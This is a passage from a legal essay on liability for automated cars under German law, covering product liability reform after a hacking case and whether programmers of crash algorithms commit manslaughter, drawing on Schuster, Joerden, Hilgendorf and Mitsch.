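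Suppose a manager at the operator postponed a required security update, and the attacker got in through that gap. The manager breached a duty, and without the breach the worker would be alive. Even so, Schuster does not conclude that the manager is guilty of negligent homicide. He writes that objective attribution would probably not extend to every remote harm on the road, particularly if a third party caused it intentionally. In his slides, he puts a question mark after "objective attribution".

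His doubt comes from the principle that people are responsible for their own actions and not for what others freely choose to do. But the duty to secure a system exists because other people attack it. If every deliberate attack broke the chain of attribution, nobody could be guilty of negligent homicide for ignoring that duty, however predictable the attack. German courts do not apply the principle that strictly. In 2013 a Stuttgart court convicted the father of the Winnenden school shooter of negligent homicide because he had left his pistol unlocked in a wardrobe, where his son took it.

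The comparison supports attribution if the rule was meant to prevent this kind of harm. Gun storage rules clearly were, but this is less clear for the old TMG duty, which protected computer systems and personal data of every kind, from online shops to newspapers. The case for attribution is stronger if the manager broke a rule written for vehicles, such as the duty under section 1f of the Road Traffic Act to secure a driverless car's electronics against attack. Even then, the prosecutor must prove that the update would have kept this attacker out, which is difficult if the attacker knew a second way in.

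### The new product liability law

Schuster doubted that the Product Liability Act of 1989 could help victims of false data. The Act covered only movable things and electricity, and data from a cloud has no physical form. He took the express mention of electricity to mean that the legislature wanted to exclude everything else intangible, and he saw the database mainly as a service. Other lawyers already disagreed with him in 2015.

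The EU has now largely settled the dispute for civil law. In October 2026 the Bundestag passed a law to implement the new Product Liability Directive. The law applies from 9 December 2026 (Nicolas 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Under the government's February bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung 2026), software is a product however the provider supplies it. A digital service counts as a component if the product could not perform one of its functions without it. If a faulty component makes the car defective, the component's maker is liable alongside the car manufacturer, provided the car manufacturer built it in or agreed to its connection.

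The recitals of the Directive, the European Union's *Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), give the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of such a service. They also state that information as such is not a product. Schuster was therefore right about a map file alone, but the service that supplies it to the car now falls under product liability. The worker's family could claim against the car manufacturer and probably the database operator without proving that anyone was careless. The operator might reply that the car can drive well without the database. A court would then have to decide whether seeing round bends is a separate function.

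The new rules are also strict about hacking. Under the German government's bill, a court deciding whether a car is defective must consider the cybersecurity requirements that affect its safety. If the defect is a missing security update and the manufacturer can still update the software, the manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that the car was safe when sold. A third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim, even if that third party is a hacker whose crime may save a manager from conviction. The manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have detected the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time.

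Cars already on the road mostly stay under the old law, because the Directive covers products that come onto the market after 8 December 2026. The *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected that date by one day.

None of this changes the Criminal Code. The reform makes it easier to obtain compensation, partly through new rules on the burden of proof, but in a criminal trial any doubt still benefits the defendant. But the reform may bring some cases to a prosecutor's attention, because civil courts will be able to order companies to disclose relevant evidence. A family that sues over a death may, for example, learn from an internal email who decided to postpone the update.

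## Programming a car for an unavoidable crash

A car can also kill someone while every part of it works as its developers intended. In an example from Jan Joerden's chapter in Hilgendorf's volume, five people in a car roll out of a garage driveway into the path of an automated car that can no longer stop in time. The automated car will kill all five if it keeps going straight, or a child playing on the pavement if it swerves there. A human driver would probably react by reflex, but the automated car follows a crash algorithm (*Notstandsalgorithmus*), which is programmed in advance to determine how the car acts when it can no longer avoid a collision.

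This advance decision can turn a case of negligence into intentional homicide, because accepting a possible death is enough for intent. A programmer who writes a rule for swerving onto the pavement has thought about that death. The charge could be manslaughter under section 212 StGB, which normally carries at least five years in prison. In his reply to Joerden, Schuster gives the example of a car programmed to run over a cyclist rather than a group of small children. He expects that no programmer will want to risk such a charge, so criminal law could delay the technology.

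Hilgendorf argues that manufacturers and programmers do not act with intent, because nobody knows beforehand when, where or to whom deaths will happen, even if some are statistically almost certain. Joerden answers a similar argument with the example of someone who plants a time bomb, who is guilty of intentional killing without knowing who will walk past. Joerden's argument is stronger, at least for a rule that steers a car at somebody. Every car manufacturer knows that people will die in accidents with its cars, and that knowledge alone does not make anyone a killer, but an ordinary manufacturer does not write an instruction to hit one person in order to miss others.

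In *Die Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, Mitsch (2018) criticises other authors for overlooking a problem of timing. Under section 22 StGB, an attempt begins when a person directly sets about committing the offence. If a fatal crash makes the programmer guilty of intentional killing, the programmer must already have been guilty of attempted manslaughter at some earlier point. Mitsch asks whether the attempt began when the programmer wrote the software or only as the car approached the collision, and he leaves the question open. If it began with the software, prosecutors could charge programmers with attempted manslaughter even if their cars had never hit anyone.

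### The switchman

Joerden's solution rests on a case that the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel published in 1951. English-speaking philosophers discuss a similar case as the trolley problem. In Joerden's version, a passenger train with 100 people on board is about to hit an ammunition train. A switchman can divert the passenger train onto another track, where it will kill five workers. According to the prevailing German view, he must not divert the train.

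Diverting the train would fulfil the elements of manslaughter five times over. Self-defence does not justify it, because the workers are not attacking anyone. Necessity under section 34 StGB allows harm to one interest only if the protected interest substantially outweighs it. The switchman could therefore divert the train into a sheep, but not into five workers to save 100 people, because German law does not count lives against each other. He may still be excused. Section 35 excuses people who save themselves, a relative or someone close to them, and most scholars recognise an unwritten excuse for saving strangers in such tragic situations. An excused act is still unlawful, so Joerden concludes that a passer-by with a rifle could lawfully shoot the switchman if there were no other way to save the workers.

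Joerden applies the same reasoning to the car. A human driver may not swerve onto the child to save the five, so nobody may program a car to do it. The excuse does not help the programmer, who is under no acute pressure and can choose the lawful version. Joerden also rejects a random generator, because it would choose between a lawful and an unlawful option, like one that decided whether a car drives through town at 50 or 100 km/h. He does not accept permitted risk as a justification either. The classic case of permitted risk is a firefighter who throws a child from a fifth-floor window because that is the child's last chance of surviving a fire. The firefighter endangers the child to save that same child, whereas the car would kill the child on the pavement to save others.

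He is less sure that the ban on counting lives holds for very large numbers. The Federal Constitutional Court upheld the ban in 2006, when it struck down a law allowing the military to shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. Joerden doubts that anyone would insist on the ban if the plane were heading for a nuclear power station, but he wants to keep it for the small numbers involved in road accidents. He asks which programming the law allows and leaves open whether the programmer would be the main offender or only an accessory of the person who uses the car.

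### Does the comparison hold?

Schuster, whose task was to argue for the technology, found this result sobering for the car industry. When in doubt, the car would keep going and kill whoever was in front of it. He does not dispute the rule for the switchman, but he identifies three principles behind it and asks whether they apply to a programmer.

The first principle is that every human life has the same rank and that nobody has to sacrifice themselves for others, however many there are. Schuster keeps this principle, without which the law could require a healthy person to die so that surgeons could use the organs to save five patients. But it does not settle what the switchman should do, because the workers' and passengers' lives rank equally, so the other two principles decide the case.

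Under the second principle, people who are already safe deserve more protection than people who can only hope for rescue. The workers are on a safe track, while the passengers need someone to divert the train. Schuster replies that nobody is in either position when the programmer writes the code. The same person may later be the lone pedestrian whom the car hits or part of the group that it spares.

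The third principle is that killing by an act weighs more heavily than letting someone die. The switchman can leave the lever alone, but a programmer who continues with the work has to write some command. "Brake without steering" is also a command, and it can be just as deadly as a command to swerve. On a bend, it is unclear whether going straight on means following the lane or leaving the road and driving into a field.

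Schuster's point about acts and omissions is the stronger of the two. Joerden treats driving on into the five people as an omission, a failure to swerve. Hilgendorf objects that most injuries on the road would then be omissions too, and that a marksman who hits someone has done more than fail to miss. The second principle is harder to set aside. The child may have no secured position when the programmer writes the code, but has one when the car arrives, which is when the child needs the law's protection.

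Hilgendorf argues that the car must not swerve onto a bystander, because this would improve other people's chances of survival at the expense of someone who was safe. He allows the car to minimize the number of deaths only among people who were in the same danger from the start. If three children jump in front of a car and it can steer either into two of them or into the third, it should hit the third. Killing that child is still unlawful, but it is the lesser wrong. To counter the view that the number of deaths never matters, he imagines a "Bavaria-friendly" algorithm that kills as few people as possible south of the river Main and as many as possible north of it.

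### A collision of duties

If programming the car counts as an act whatever the code makes the car do, every version of the code may breach a duty not to kill. Schuster's first possible defence is a collision of duties (*Pflichtenkollision*), in which a person has several duties and cannot fulfil them all. German lawyers have long recognised this defence for duties to act. A lifeguard who can save only one of two drowning swimmers may choose between them, because nobody can be legally required to do the impossible. Schuster draws a comparison with the allocation of donor organs. In 2015 there were 1,233 seriously ill patients on the waiting list for a liver and only 730 livers, but nobody would think of prosecuting the doctors who write the allocation rules.

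It is less clear whether two prohibitions can collide. Schuster thinks they can. The philosopher Christian Wolff wrote in the 18th century that they never do, and Joerden explains that a person can obey any number of prohibitions at once by doing nothing. Schuster offers two counterexamples in which doing nothing is no way out. A driver may be stuck at a junction where, after a change in the traffic layout, all four streets are one-way streets leading towards it. And in the crush at the 2010 Love Parade, a person whom the crowd pushed forward might have had to step on one of two people who had fallen.

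Schuster himself raises the objection that the programmer can avoid the dilemma by declining the work. He replies that refusing would gain nothing, because about 3,000 people would still die on German roads every year and other countries would develop the technology instead. That is a good reason for parliament to permit crash algorithms, but it does not show that the programmer had no choice.

A better reply is that a driverless car will do something in an emergency even if its developers wrote no special rule for it, so they can avoid the decision only by not building the car. A state that approves driverless cars can hardly punish their developers for every way such a car could behave. Developers would still not be free to choose any behaviour, since a court might decide that only braking in the lane was lawful. Schuster neither adopts nor rejects this defence.

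Schuster also notes that if the collision of duties justified the killing, the victim might lose the right to resist, because people normally have to tolerate lawful acts. He therefore considers whether the programmer's conduct might not fulfil the elements of the offence at all. The programmer would then go unpunished, but the child's father could still do whatever was necessary to stop the car.

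### A lower risk for everyone

The second defence is that the death would not be objectively attributable to the programmer if the programming created no danger of which the law disapproves. Schuster points out that programmers write a rule for a possible accident involving people nobody can yet identify, whereas the switchman decides the fate of particular people. If the rule spares larger groups, it lowers the number of deaths and so, before any accident, each person's chance of being killed, including that of the people who later die because of it. Schuster adopts this idea from the philosophers Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, who compare it with vaccination campaigns, which protect people from a disease but seriously harm a few of them.

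Schuster calls the exclusion of attribution only a conceivable approach. He admits that permitted risk belongs to the law of negligence, while the case of a programmer who accepts a death falls under the law of intent.

The following example is invented and is not Schuster's. In a population of one million, there are 60 crashes a year in which a car must hit either five people straight ahead or one person at the side. Each year 300 people die if the cars always go straight on, but only 60 die if they always swerve. If chance alone decides who stands where, a rule of always swerving cuts each person's annual risk of dying in such a crash from 3 to 0.6 in 10,000, so everyone has good reason to agree to it.

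Now suppose that the lone person always comes from the same 100,000 people, perhaps those who walk to work alone along busy roads, and that none of them is ever in one of the groups. If the cars go straight on, these people face no risk from such crashes. If the cars spare the five, all 60 deaths are among them, and their risk rises from 0 to 6 in 10,000. Total deaths fall by as much as before, but these people are worse off under the rule and have no reason to agree to it.

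Real roads would lie somewhere in between. A person gains from the rule if they are more likely to be in the group than to be the one at the side. Suppose the 100,000 walkers, who are a tenth of the population, also make up a tenth of the people in the groups. If the cars go straight on, 30 walkers die each year, a risk of 3 in 10,000. The rule makes walkers worse off only if they are more than half of the 60 lone victims. Schuster's argument therefore holds even if the risks are quite unequal, but somebody would have to check who the lone victims are likely to be.

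A manufacturer might answer that the walkers also gain from automated driving as a whole, because it prevents many other accidents. But it does so through better sensors and faster braking, which the manufacturer could provide without sending cars onto the pavement. Joerden similarly objects to the comparison with vaccination, because nobody designs a vaccine to kill a particular person under set conditions so that several others survive. He also wonders why people who want to lower the risk for everyone do not begin with speed limits.

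Other criminal lawyers disagree about permitted risk. Armin Engländer rejects it because different programming could have prevented the death. Hilgendorf, replying to him, accepts it, but only as a limit on the duty of care. He argues that makers are not negligent in developing a crash-avoidance system if they keep the harm as low as technology reasonably allows, even though each killing of an innocent person remains unlawful. He compares such systems to airbags, which save many lives but occasionally kill someone. The comparison is imperfect because an airbag mainly endangers the people it is meant to protect, whereas the pedestrian does not benefit from the swerve.

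Mitsch also considers permitted risk the right solution and lists Schuster's RAW article among the works that support it. He argues that ordinary necessity does not fit because Section 34 requires a present danger, and there is none while the programmer is at work. The programming itself creates the danger for the person the car will later swerve into.

Schuster's second defence is therefore most convincing when everyone the car might hit is already in its path. It is weakest when the car swerves onto the pavement, because the rule then endangers someone who was safe.

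### Whom may the car spare?

In his slides, Schuster is certain that a car should damage property rather than injure people. He considers saving as many people as possible better than choosing at random. He says the car should "perhaps" favour children, whom the Civil Code does not hold liable for motor accidents until they are ten. He also suggests that people who helped cause the danger might count for less, and that some preference for passengers is probably desirable from the industry's point of view. Apart from the possible preference for children, he thinks age should play no role, and neither should anyone's supposed social value.

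In June 2017 the German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving, which included Hilgendorf, published twenty rules. In 2021 Parliament adopted some of the same ideas in section 1e(2) StVG, which sets technical requirements for driverless cars. Both texts put human life above property, as Schuster does, but they contradict him on children. The Commission prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, and section 1e rules out weighting by personal characteristics when a car cannot avoid endangering one life or another. A programmer who favoured children would now break a written rule and could hardly claim to have created no disapproved danger.

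The two texts are less clear about numbers. The Commission forbids offsetting victims against one another, but says that general programming to reduce the number of injured people may be justifiable. It also says that people who help create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who are not involved. Section 1e requires a system that avoids and reduces harm, but it does not specify whether five lives count for more than one. The size of a group is not a personal characteristic, so the wording could allow Schuster's rule. But programming a car to kill the child on the pavement to save five people in another car would conflict with the Commission's rule against sacrificing uninvolved people.

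The same protection counts against a preference for passengers, who take part in creating the risk by using the car. A 2022 EU regulation on the approval of fully automated vehicles more explicitly prohibits subordinating the protection of people outside the car to that of people inside. Manufacturers may therefore refuse to sacrifice passengers, but may not rank them first. Hilgendorf had gone further in 2017 and would have let manufacturers always protect passengers, unless passengers and outsiders were in the same danger from the start. Manufacturers do face commercial pressure to put passengers first. Schuster cites six studies by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, in which 1,928 participants generally approved of cars that save the greatest number but were less keen to buy one themselves.

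Section 1e does not clearly exclude fault as a criterion, since fault is a matter of conduct, but a car may be unable to judge it. Mitsch quotes Thomas Weigend, who doubts that sensors could tell whether a man in the road is drunk, has had a heart attack or is a police officer on duty. Mitsch adds the case of a man pointing a pistol, who may be a robber or an officer making a lawful arrest. Engländer, by contrast, assumes that a car can identify the person who caused the danger. Software has become much better at interpreting scenes since then, but blame often depends on events before the car arrived, which its cameras did not record.

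Section 1e does not specify whether a programmer who follows it is safe from a charge of manslaughter. Joerden had suggested that if parliament approved cars with crash algorithms, criminal courts might have to treat the approval as a permission, within constitutional limits. This argument is probably a programmer's best defence today, because it is hard to call a danger disapproved when parliament has regulated it and an authority has approved it. There is still no known German judgment on the point. The defence is weakest on whether a car may kill one person to save five, the question that divided Schuster and Joerden, because the statute does not address it.
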